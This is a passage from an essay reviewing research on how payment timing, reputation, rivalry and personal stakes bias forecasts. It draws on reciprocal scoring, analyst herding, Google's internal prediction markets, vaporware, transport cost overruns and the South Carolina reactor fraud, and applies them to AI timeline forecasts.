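Organisers could pay everyone on a fixed date, whatever happens before then. This removes the incentive to favour early dates, but someone who discounts at 5% a year values a dollar paid in 20 years at 37 cents today, so the payment does less to encourage careful work. To shorten some waits, organisers can ask several questions, such as whether the technology will exist in 2030, 2035 and 2040, and pay for each on its own date, though the answers give a coarser forecast than a full distribution. Organisers also can't stop a forecaster's friends and followers from giving credit early. Hoga and Lehmann nevertheless consider paying on a fixed date the best option for most purposes, because it is simple.

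Organisers could instead increase the reward over time to offset discounting. At a discount rate of 5%, a score paid after 20 years would have to be 2.7 times as large as one paid immediately. The organisers would also need to know each forecaster's discount rate. In the 20-year example, if rewards grow at 5%, a forecaster who doesn't discount does best to report a median of 12.4 years, which is 2.4 years too late, while one who discounts at 10% does best to report 7.6 years.

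Betting markets can use interest for the same purpose, as Hanson proposed. Even when everyone is certain that a technology won't arrive within five years, a coupon that pays $1 if it doesn't arrive is worth only 78 cents today to anyone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere. The opposite coupon, which pays $1 if the technology does arrive, can therefore trade at 22 cents although the event is impossible. Polymarket, a large prediction market, has offered a 4% annual reward for holding positions in certain markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate". That reward should lower the 22-cent price to about 5 cents. A market rate of interest is easier to find than a person's own discount rate, but a trader who is more impatient than the market would still prefer the bet that can pay early.

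Another option is to offer no reward, but that would give up the benefits of paying for accuracy, including the narrower partisan gaps in inflation forecasts. Forecasters would also still compete for reputation, which is mainly what the Metaculus forecasters were competing for.

Finally, analysts could correct the forecasts afterwards, but they would have to know how much each person had misreported. A reported median of 7.6 years might come from someone whose true median is 10 and who discounts at 5%, or from an honest person whose true median is 7.6. Applying the same correction to both would push the honest person's median past 7.6 years.

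### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Organisers can avoid the wait by basing payment on something that will be known soon, such as what other forecasters think. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Payment can be made as soon as the forecasting ends, whenever the event happens. The method also works for questions that will never have an observable answer, such as how many people would have died under a different policy.

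Each forecaster has to believe that the others are trying to find the truth. Karger and colleagues describe three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. All three could say zero without doing research, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does careful research, and expects careful research to lead to the same figure, the other two have to do the research as well to win.

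Karger and colleagues warn that rewarding forecasters for matching another team's forecast could fail in several ways. A forecaster who thinks the others are biased gains by copying the bias, and one with private information gains by ignoring it if the other team won't have it. They suggest using large teams to reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Forecasters might also be lazy or collude with a friend on the other team, so organisers should keep the teams anonymous and monitor how people reach their forecasts.

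These safeguards would work less well for forecasts of when a company will finish a new technology. An engineer there may know about a failed test that no outsider could discover, and would do best to leave it out. If both teams accept the same fashionable date, a forecaster who privately expects a later date earns more by repeating the fashionable one.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly divided the participants into three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group's prizes went to the most accurate forecasters, another's to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's, and the control group's to participants drawn at random. The table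 gives the median participant's error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

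Paying people to match superforecasters improved their central estimates as much as paying them for accuracy did. It worked slightly less well across the full range of estimates, which included the values they thought the outcome had a 5% or 95% chance of falling below. This large, randomised experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to take care. But participants were forecasting less than a month ahead, on subjects with plenty of published data, and were trying to match a panel they knew to be expert. Someone predicting a new technology 20 years ahead has neither plenty of data nor a panel known to be expert.

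Karger and colleagues also ran a two-week tournament in the summer of 2020, in which two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both forecast far too few deaths. Their median estimate for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the official total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had already reported just under 317,000 by late September.

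Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The incentive to guess what others think therefore affected some forecasts, though apparently not by much.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends scores of this kind as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores when outcomes are slow to arrive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used them for its long-run questions, which included the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers instead rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events and correct guesses about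 other people's forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at about 0.4%, and the specialists put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Payments based on other people's forecasts can't show which group is right.

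Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extend the idea to a market that never needs an outcome. Traders report their predictions in turn, and after each report the market has some chance of closing. It then pays all but a few traders according to how well their predictions match the final one. They prove that a trader does best to be honest if they expect everyone else to be honest. But a trader who expects later traders to repeat a popular date has a reason to repeat it too.

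## How reputation and rivalry move forecasts

Forecasters who are paid for matching one another have an obvious reason to repeat a popular date. Reputation alone can have the same effect, because clients, employers and readers compare each forecast with everyone else's. It can also push forecasters away from the popular date, since a forecaster who only repeats it is easy to ignore. Which effect is stronger depends on what the audience rewards.

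### Looking well informed

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two theories of how forecasters behave strategically. In the first, forecasters want the market to believe they have good information. In the second, they compete in a contest with fixed rules.

Suppose the consensus date for a technology is 2035, and a forecaster's private research points to 2029. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 2032. An audience that knows the consensus and trusts the forecaster can infer from the 2032 forecast that the private research pointed to 2029. When the technology arrives, the audience judges the forecaster by how close that research came to the actual date.

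The forecaster's own best guess is 2032, so they want the audience to think their research pointed to 2032. To give that impression, they forecast 2033.5, halfway between their best guess and the consensus of 2035. Their wish to look well informed has moved the forecast a year and a half toward the consensus.

An audience that expects this will correct for it and take 2033.5 to mean that the research pointed to 2029. The forecaster would then have to say 2034.25 to give the same impression as before, and the audience could correct for that too, so exact dates stop being believable. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when the market understands the forecasters' incentives, forecasts become imprecise but no longer lean toward the consensus. In this example, the forecaster might say only that the technology will arrive "earlier than most people think". Listeners can believe this because someone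 whose research pointed to a late date would gain nothing by saying it.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed that reports were honest. Suppose an expert's evidence is right 70% of the time and points to a breakthrough this decade. If everyone had put the chance of a breakthrough at 50%, the evidence raises it to 70%, and predicting a breakthrough is the best way to look right. If everyone had put it at 10%, the same evidence raises it to only 21%. When people are already this confident that no breakthrough is coming, the expert will probably look better informed by agreeing with them, so the evidence never reaches the public.

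### Competing for one prize

A contest with a single prize changes a forecaster's incentives, because only the closest forecast wins. Suppose the consensus date is 2035, the consensus and each person's private research both have a typical error (standard deviation) of six years, and many rivals all forecast honestly. Each rival averages the consensus and their own research, so their forecasts cluster between 2035 and the actual date, and few are as far from 2035 as the actual date is.

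A forecaster whose research points to 2029 is about 22% less likely to be right by forecasting that date than by forecasting 2032. But a correct forecast of 2029 would be shared with about 31% fewer rivals than a correct forecast of 2032. Forecasting 2029 therefore gives a 13% better chance of winning. It is also the best choice of any date, so a forecaster who wants to win should ignore the consensus.

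If everyone reasons this way, the outlying dates become more crowded and the advantage shrinks. When rivals give a weight *w* to their own research and the rest to the consensus, the best reply gives one's own research a weight of

1/(2 − ((1 − *w*)/*w*)²)

Against honest rivals (*w* = 0.5), a forecaster's best weight on their own information is 1, which means ignoring the consensus. Against rivals who all ignore the consensus (*w* = 1), it is 0.5, the honest forecast. At about 0.62, each forecaster's weight is the best reply to everyone else's. Ottaviani and Sørensen show more generally that forecasts in such a contest are too far apart.

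The table gives the forecast under each motive, first for the person whose research points to 2029 and then for someone whose research points to 2041.

| What the forecaster wants | Research points to 2029 | Research points to 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 2032 | 2038 |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 2033.5 | 2036.5 |
| To win the only prize, against honest rivals | 2029 | 2041 |
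| To win the only prize, against rivals with the same aim | 2031.3 | 2038.7 |

Reputation and rivalry can each make a forecast earlier or later, depending on whether the forecaster's own evidence points to a date before or after the consensus, so neither motive inherently favours early dates.

Witkowski and colleagues show the same effect with probabilities. In their example, one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, another thinks it is 90% likely, and the better score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports more than 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can always give people a strict reason to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone decide the winner.

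Some competitors choose their forecasts to improve their chances of winning a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

As a remedy, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance and gains or loses half the difference between their scores. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by saying so and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. Honesty now improves the odds, but only by about one percentage point, and the result depends almost entirely on luck.

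When there are many questions, organizers can solve this problem by running a separate lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This guarantees honest forecasts only if learning one answer wouldn't change a forecaster's view of the others. Technology milestones often don't meet this condition, because a delay to one usually leads forecasters to expect the next one later too.

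Exaggeration can also help people who average forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, under certain assumptions, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. In the example above, suppose the technology arrives in 2029 and a large crowd's private research is right on average. The honest forecasts average 2032, because every forecaster gives weight to the same mistaken consensus, while the contest forecasts average 2031.3. More sophisticated ways of combining forecasts account for the shared consensus and can make use of honest forecasts.

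### Credit for predicting the disaster

The public tends to judge forecasters only after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes to show the effect of this. A skilled forecaster could foresee part of each outcome, but two-thirds of the variance was chance. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the skilled forecast. A third forecaster knew only the long-run average. The table gives their mean absolute errors.

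| Forecaster | All outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64 (about the highest 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the cases that make the news. Extreme outcomes usually result in large part from chance, which no honest forecast includes. When the outcome was 3, for example, the skilled forecaster had predicted 1 on average and the extremist 3.5.

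Lerch and colleagues list headlines about economists who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, among them The Guardian's "He told us so". Forecasters who don't warn can face criminal charges. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

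Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that people who correctly predict an extreme event are likely to be poor forecasters in general, because they tend to get excited about every new idea. Data from two laboratory experiments and from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists supported their argument.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how a forecaster whom people judge only after a catastrophe loses nothing by exaggerating the risk, since nobody checks the forecast if the catastrophe doesn't come. Hoga and Lehmann point out that when people merely pay more attention after a dramatic event, the incentive has the same structure as the bias toward early dates on forecasting sites. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and expects five times as much attention if it arrives as if it doesn't.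 The forecaster then does best by multiplying the odds by five and reporting 36%.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what forecasters predicted instead of by what happened. For example, a reader could collect every technology that someone said would arrive within five years and count how many did. This is hard because people keep few records of forgettable predictions.

### Standing by an earlier forecast

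Reputation also affects whether people update a forecast. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, Lukyanov (2026) models two experts who each make a yes-or-no forecast, receive new evidence and then forecast again. The experts know their own ability, but the market has to infer it from both forecasts once the outcome is known, and pays them accordingly.

When new evidence conflicts with old, able experts always follow the new evidence, while less able ones sometimes repeat their earlier forecast. They do this because an expert who was right twice looks more able than one who was right at first and then switched to a wrong answer.

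In one of Lukyanov's examples, a less able expert's first evidence is right 55% of the time and their later evidence 62.5%. When the two conflict, the later evidence is right about 58% of the time. These experts still keep their first forecast in 22–25% of such cases, and in 53–55% if they learn that a colleague's first forecast agreed with theirs.

Lukyanov then adds a bonus for a correct final forecast. The bonus makes an expert who has heard nothing from a colleague more willing to revise, because the new evidence is the better guide, but it makes an expert whose colleague agreed less willing. If 40% of experts are able, a first forecast that a colleague agrees with is right about 59% of the time, so an expert who wants to be right should keep it. Keeping it leaves the reader of both forecasts worse off, because they could already see the colleague's opinion and now never learn about the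 conflicting evidence.

For a less able expert who hears nothing from colleagues, the bonus must be about 40–43% of the pay gap between an expert everyone knows to be able and one everyone knows not to be. If the bonus is at most a tenth of that gap, there is also a stable situation in which all experts repeat their first forecasts whatever they learn, because the bonus is worth less than the reputation they would lose by revising.

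Lukyanov instead proposes controlling what the experts hear. Until the final forecasts are in, the organiser tells a forecaster about some of the cases where a colleague agrees and none where the colleague disagrees, so hearing nothing is a mild hint of disagreement. In the example, this produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing the forecaster everything. Metaculus already does something simpler on many questions by hiding the community's forecast at first.

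The model is untested, and it depends on the outcome becoming known soon after the revision. People who follow AGI forecasts must judge a revision years before they can know whether it was an improvement. They can hardly reward a forecaster for being wrong and then right, so they may judge by whether the forecaster has been consistent or whether they like the new date.

### Financial analysts and economists

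Stock analysts are easier to study than technology forecasters because companies report their earnings every few months. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus.

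Financial analysts seem to respond to concerns about their reputation. Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that analysts with more experience, better track records and larger employers were more likely to make bold forecasts.

Rivalry can reverse the pattern. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* uses data from 1991 to 2007 to study analysts competing for "All-star" status and for standing within their own firms. Analysts who were behind partway through a competition period were more likely than the leaders to become bolder in the rest of it. The effect was stronger near the end and among inexperienced analysts, the same group that risks dismissal for boldness. Analysts who are already losing probably have less to fear from standing out.

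Some employers also reward optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who predicted higher earnings than the consensus were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. When analysts covered shares that their own employer was helping to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on favourable forecasts. Technology forecasters whose audiences prefer early dates face incentives more like these than like those in the consensus and contest models. But the study was observational, and analysts who predict high earnings may have other traits that employers like.

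The best-known study of economists who forecast the whole economy is Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*. Lamont analysed two decades of Business Week's year-end forecasts, in which economists predicted the next year's unemployment, national output and other measures. As forecasters became older and better established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that "what they get paid for is their reputation", meaning that their pay depends on whether they improve the firm's image or bring in clients.

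If reputation is the cause, the pattern should disappear when nobody can tell who made which forecast. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that keeps its forecasters anonymous, and the results contradicted Lamont's. That fits the reputational explanation, but the two surveys differ in more than anonymity. A cleaner test would randomly assign economists in the same survey to sign their forecasts or remain anonymous.

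Studies have found that established analysts and economists make bolder forecasts, but differ on whether bold forecasts are more accurate. Clement and Tse found bold earnings forecasts more accurate than those near the consensus, while Lamont found radical economic forecasts less accurate. Private information may explain the difference. An analyst can learn things about a company that other analysts don't know, so a bold forecast may contain something new. Economists mostly work from the same official statistics, so they have fewer good reasons to disagree. A bold date for a new technology therefore deserves more attention when it comes from someone who has seen unpublished results than from a commentator who has read the same announcements as everyone else.

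### Judging the method or the result

An organisation can hold forecasters accountable for their results or for their reasoning. Psychologists long favoured judging the reasoning, because they thought people who must answer for results become defensive and cling to earlier choices. Tetlock and several colleagues, led by Welton Chang, tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament and published the results in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither.

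Forecasters held accountable for either their accuracy or their reasoning did better than those who weren't. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over ten months. But those accountable for reasoning wrote explanations that helped others forecast better. Holding people accountable for both kept some of each advantage.

The tournament's questions closed within months, so forecasters held accountable for accuracy could learn from their mistakes. An organisation can check long-range forecasts only against intermediate milestones, and otherwise has to judge the forecasters' reasoning. Judging reasoning makes it easier for forecasters to please an audience, because people tend to rate reasoning more highly when they agree with its conclusion.

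### Revising a date in public

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems surpassing people at almost everything by the end of 2027. It attracted a great deal of attention. Its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said later that year that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030.

The change was smaller than it looked to the many readers who remembered only the year in the title. Kokotajlo and the other writers had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were already somewhat later. The two figures differ for the same reason that the most common driving time in the commuting example was shorter than the median.

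Each of the motives described above could account for part of this history. Competition for attention would encourage a date like 2027, which was far outside most experts' forecasts, and a wish to look well informed would encourage a move to 2030, which was closer to the consensus. Honest updating would have produced the same move. The timing slightly favours honest updating, because Kokotajlo moved the date well before 2027 was over, when he could have kept it for at least another year without being proved wrong.

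By contrast, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates over the past five years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Between two surveys held a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that individual forecasters occasionally move their dates later. Someone who does so while others are moving earlier is somewhat harder to accuse of following the crowd.

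Nobody appears to have measured how the revision affected Kokotajlo's standing. Sarma and colleagues thank him for feedback on their 2026 report, along with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society much more gradually. At least one research institution therefore valued the advice of both, although Kokotajlo may have given his before changing the date. One case is also weak evidence of how audiences treat people who revise. Better evidence would come from comparing many forecasters' audiences, invitations and citations before and after they changed their dates, including forecasters who moved their dates earlier.

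## Delivery dates and technology forecasts by people with a stake, outside AI

Stock analysts and economists mostly forecast what other people will do, whereas engineers, managers and executives often forecast products they are building or selling themselves, and usually know more about those products than anyone else. Researchers have compared these insiders' forecasts with those of less involved colleagues and, in some industries, with what happened.

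### Experts on their own field

In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers the same questions at least twice and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Governments have used these surveys to choose which technologies to support. In many of them, experts rate their own knowledge of each topic, so a researcher can compare the specialists' answers with everyone else's.

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998 to compare how optimistic different experts were. The more experts claimed to know about a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated themselves highest, people working in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether innovations would be realised. When a question asks whether something will happen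 by a fixed date, more confidence that it will amounts to forecasting an earlier date.

Tichy's two reasons are that specialists are involved in their field and that they underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product people adopt. The Austrian experts may also have had something to gain. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight*, the science ministry started that survey in 1996 to help set research priorities and find niches in which Austria could lead within 15 years. Experts who called their own field promising could reasonably hope for funding, and nobody was going to pay them for being accurate.

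The 15-year forecast period ran until about 2013, so in 2002 Tichy could compare the Austrian experts' forecasts with one another but not with the outcomes. The specialists may have been right and the others too pessimistic, though Tichy thinks otherwise and recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less about the subject.

### Staff markets on company deadlines

Companies' internal betting markets provide better evidence because the questions close within months. Google ran one from 2005 to 2007, inviting all its employees to bet play money on questions such as whether Gmail would launch a chat feature by the end of the quarter. Each quarter the company converted the play money into raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes, or about $25–100 per active trader.

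Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed this market and two others. Ford's staff bet on weekly car sales and on whether focus groups would like proposed features. A small group at Koch Industries, which makes fuel, chemicals and other materials, bet mainly on outside events such as commodity prices. Cowgill and Zitzewitz call a bet optimistic if it backs an outcome that is good for the company, such as meeting a deadline.

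The table shows by how many percentage points prices overstated the chance of the good outcome. A negative number means that prices understated it.

| Company and subject | Markets | Overstatement | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, project deadlines | 38 | 24 | Yes |
| Google, product quality | 22 | 9 | No |
| Google, demand for its products | 51 | 4 | No |
| Google, outside news | 42 | −11 | Yes |
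| Ford, proposed car features | 48 | 11 | Yes |
| Koch, mostly outside events | 945 | −2 | No |

When the market gave a Google project an even chance of finishing on time, the fitted results imply a true chance of about 25%. The Ford figure is less certain, because betting on a feature always meant buying a coupon, and some people may prefer buying to selling. The feature markets also ran in that form for only two weeks. The abstract of the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), mentions optimism only at Google, whereas the 2013 draft named both companies.

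Google's staff were most optimistic about the outcomes they had most control over. They might have been trying to impress managers, since the company displayed the market prices on the home page of its internal website. One senior executive told a company meeting that traders had bet heavily against a hiring goal that Google had missed for six quarters in a row, and joked about being outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans and the company met the goal that quarter, apparently partly because of the pessimistic forecast.

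Other evidence suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. The friends of people working on a project bet more optimistically than other staff. The project's own members also bet more optimistically, but too few of them traded to rule out chance. New employees were more optimistic than long-serving ones. Most of the new employees had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned that a deadline is a goal rather than a forecast. Google advised teams to set targets they would meet about 65% of the time, so anyone who took a target as a forecast would expect too much.

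Optimism also rose and fell with the company's share price, as *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) had already reported. The day after a 2% rise in the share price, prices for good outcomes were 3–4 points higher, but the effect then vanished. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to mood. Employees hedging their shares would have bet against the company's projects, but with prizes this small few people would have bothered.

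The bias disappeared over the two and a half years. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to experience, but in their data on individual traders at Google, people who had traded more often were no less optimistic than others. Traders who had made money bet against the optimists, and those who had lost money were more likely to stop trading. The market improved at least partly because bad forecasters left, which doesn't happen in a company where the person who sets the launch date keeps the job. The staff's reasons for flattering management presumably hadn't changed between 2005 and 2007, so the decline in bias is also some evidence against deliberate misreporting.

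Even so, the bias grew as trading in a market continued, from close to zero in the first few trades to 16 points between the 101st and 200th. Only the busiest markets had that many trades, so the increase may reflect which projects attracted the most betting.

Staff can also forecast bad news about their own company. Gerhard Ortner ran a market on project deadlines at Siemens in the late 1990s. Traders expected a software project to miss its deadline while the company's conventional planning tools still indicated it could be met. This was only one project, and Ortner's traders may have differed from Google's in many ways.

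Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies in which senior management closed or restricted an internal prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have had legitimate reasons, such as preventing leaks that could move the share price. But a company that closes only its pessimistic markets will publish dates that are too early, even if every trader is honest.

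### Products announced before they exist

A company that announces a product early can win customers and investors and discourage competitors. Suppose a rival needs five years of sales to recover the cost of developing a similar product. If the leading firm says its version will be ready next year, the rival may expect too few customers and give up. People call a product announced this way "vaporware" if it arrives late or never.

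Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao reported in 2001 that, of 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, 47% came out more than three months late. They concluded that some firms had tried to keep rivals out by announcing dates they didn't expect to meet. Lateness alone can't establish that, since software is often late without anyone meaning to mislead. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects, 84% ran late, went over budget or left out planned features.

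Economists have disagreed about whether false announcements could be profitable. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm quote an argument, from the debate over the US antitrust case against IBM, that deliberately false announcements are highly improbable because they would ruin a firm's reputation. In 1997 Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal reported that investors do punish delays, with 101 firms losing an average of 5.25% of their market value when they announced that a product would miss its introduction date.

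A firm with a 50% chance of missing its date would therefore expect to lose about 2.6% of its value, so an early announcement pays only if deterring rivals and getting customers to wait is worth more than that. The true penalty for naming an early date is probably smaller, because some of the 5.25% loss must reflect sales that would have come late whatever date the firm had announced.

Firms differ in how much they gain from a false date. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, Ofek and Turut (2013) model an established firm that wants to stimulate demand for a new product without encouraging a rival to develop the same thing. Sometimes the firm's best choice is a false announcement. But a firm that is good at forecasting the market keeps quiet if an announcement would do little for demand, and announces its true plans if it would do a lot. So a firm can do best by being honest even when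 nobody punishes false announcements.

Bao (2008), in *Vaporware*, considers how announcing a product early affects a firm's existing sales. Customers who wait for the new product stop buying from rivals, but they also stop buying the firm's current product, and a dominant firm loses the most this way. Bao finds that misleading announcements are profitable only for firms with a small market share whose new product is a big improvement, whereas the usual view had been that dominant firms make them. If Bao is right, an early date from a newcomer with little to sell deserves more suspicion than one from a market leader.

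Inside companies, managers can be under pressure to estimate too high or too low. Participants in a study by Lorko and colleagues padded their estimates when paid only for accuracy. The paper also cites two interview studies of software managers, in which those who feared an overrun estimated too high and those who feared cancellation estimated too low. Managers are more likely to underestimate when their project needs approval.

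### Underestimated costs: lying, error or selection

The best-known data on projects that needed approval cover costs rather than delivery dates. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It compares the cost estimate decision-makers had when they approved each project with the final cost, adjusted for inflation.

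| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Of all the projects, 86% cost more than estimated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the best explanation for such one-sided errors is "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". Promoters often blame the roughness of early estimates, but roughness should produce errors in both directions. Later in the article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that they have not provided final proof. They also describe "salami tactics", in which promoters leave out safety or environmental costs at first and add them gradually once the project is under way.

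Other researchers have found smaller cost overruns. James Odeck reported in 2004 that 620 Norwegian road projects ran over by 8% on average, and that only 52% ran over. A study of 2,668 American road and bridge projects, many of them repairs, put the average at 5%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues included every project for which they could get data, which may have favored large projects with notorious budgets. A South Korean study, however, found overruns of 48% on 16 rail projects and 11% on 138 road projects, so the difference between rail and road looks fairly robust.

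One-sided errors can arise without lying, as the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau explained in 2013. Honest errors balance out only across all the projects estimated, including those that are rejected. Governments are more likely to approve a project if its cost has been accidentally underestimated, so the projects they build tend to overrun even when the forecasters are honest.

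Suppose a government is considering three railway lines that would each cost $100 million, and will build the one with the lowest estimate. The estimates are honest and independent, equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of $25 million. The chosen line will exceed its estimate unless all three estimates are too high, which happens one time in eight, so 87.5% of the lines built this way will overrun. The lowest of the three estimates averages about $79 million, and a line with that estimate would overrun by 27%. Both figures are very close to the 86% and 28% in the real data, even though every estimate in the example is honest.

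Selection also weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that honest forecasters would have learned from 70 years of overruns. If an engineer's estimates are right on average across approved and rejected projects, the engineer has no bias to correct. The officials who approve projects should adjust the estimates instead.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that roads may have smaller cost overruns than railways because of how they are funded. Much US road money goes to states by formula, while rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote, which tempts their promoters to make them look cheap. But selection would produce the same difference even if promoters were honest, because competition favors projects whose estimates are accidentally low. Projects that face no competition get built whether their estimates are accidentally high or low, so their errors should balance out. Rail estimates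 may also be more uncertain, and larger errors would strengthen the selection effect.

The example depends on the errors being independent. If the engineers for all three lines relied on the same optimistic price for tunnelling, choosing the cheapest would add little to the bias they already shared. Selection also can't explain the deliberate underestimates that forecasters admitted to Flyvbjerg in interviews. The two causes probably reinforce each other, because promoters who know that the lowest estimate wins have a reason to lower theirs. Engineers' predictions of the resources needed for complex aerospace systems are also biased, which *Optimism and calibration in risk assessment* attributes partly to the limits of people's judgement and partly to incentives.

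Dates are open to the same selection, for example when an investor backs whichever fusion company promises the earliest power plant.

### Two reactor projects with the same design

In the late 2000s, power companies in South Carolina and Georgia decided to build two reactors in each state using a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000. The South Carolina owners said theirs would be finished in 2016 and 2019, and the Georgia owners said 2016 and 2017. Lorko and colleagues cite the South Carolina project as a prominent recent example of misinformation about a schedule.

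The owners of the V.C. Summer nuclear project in South Carolina had an unusually strong incentive to forecast completion before 2021, because federal tax credits worth more than $1 billion were available only for reactors in service by then. By late 2015, the builders' completion dates for the two reactors had slipped to 2019 and 2020, which still met the deadline. Bechtel, an engineering company the owners had hired to review the project, expected the reactors to take roughly a year and a half to two years longer than the builders said, which would put at least one of them past the deadline. Executives at SCANA, the parent company of the main owner, kept telling investors that the project would qualify for the credits.

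The owners abandoned the reactors in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Kevin Marsh, SCANA's former chief executive, pleaded guilty to fraud and received a two-year prison sentence in 2021. This is a clear case of strategic misreporting, because the executives had a less favourable forecast and kept publishing the better one.

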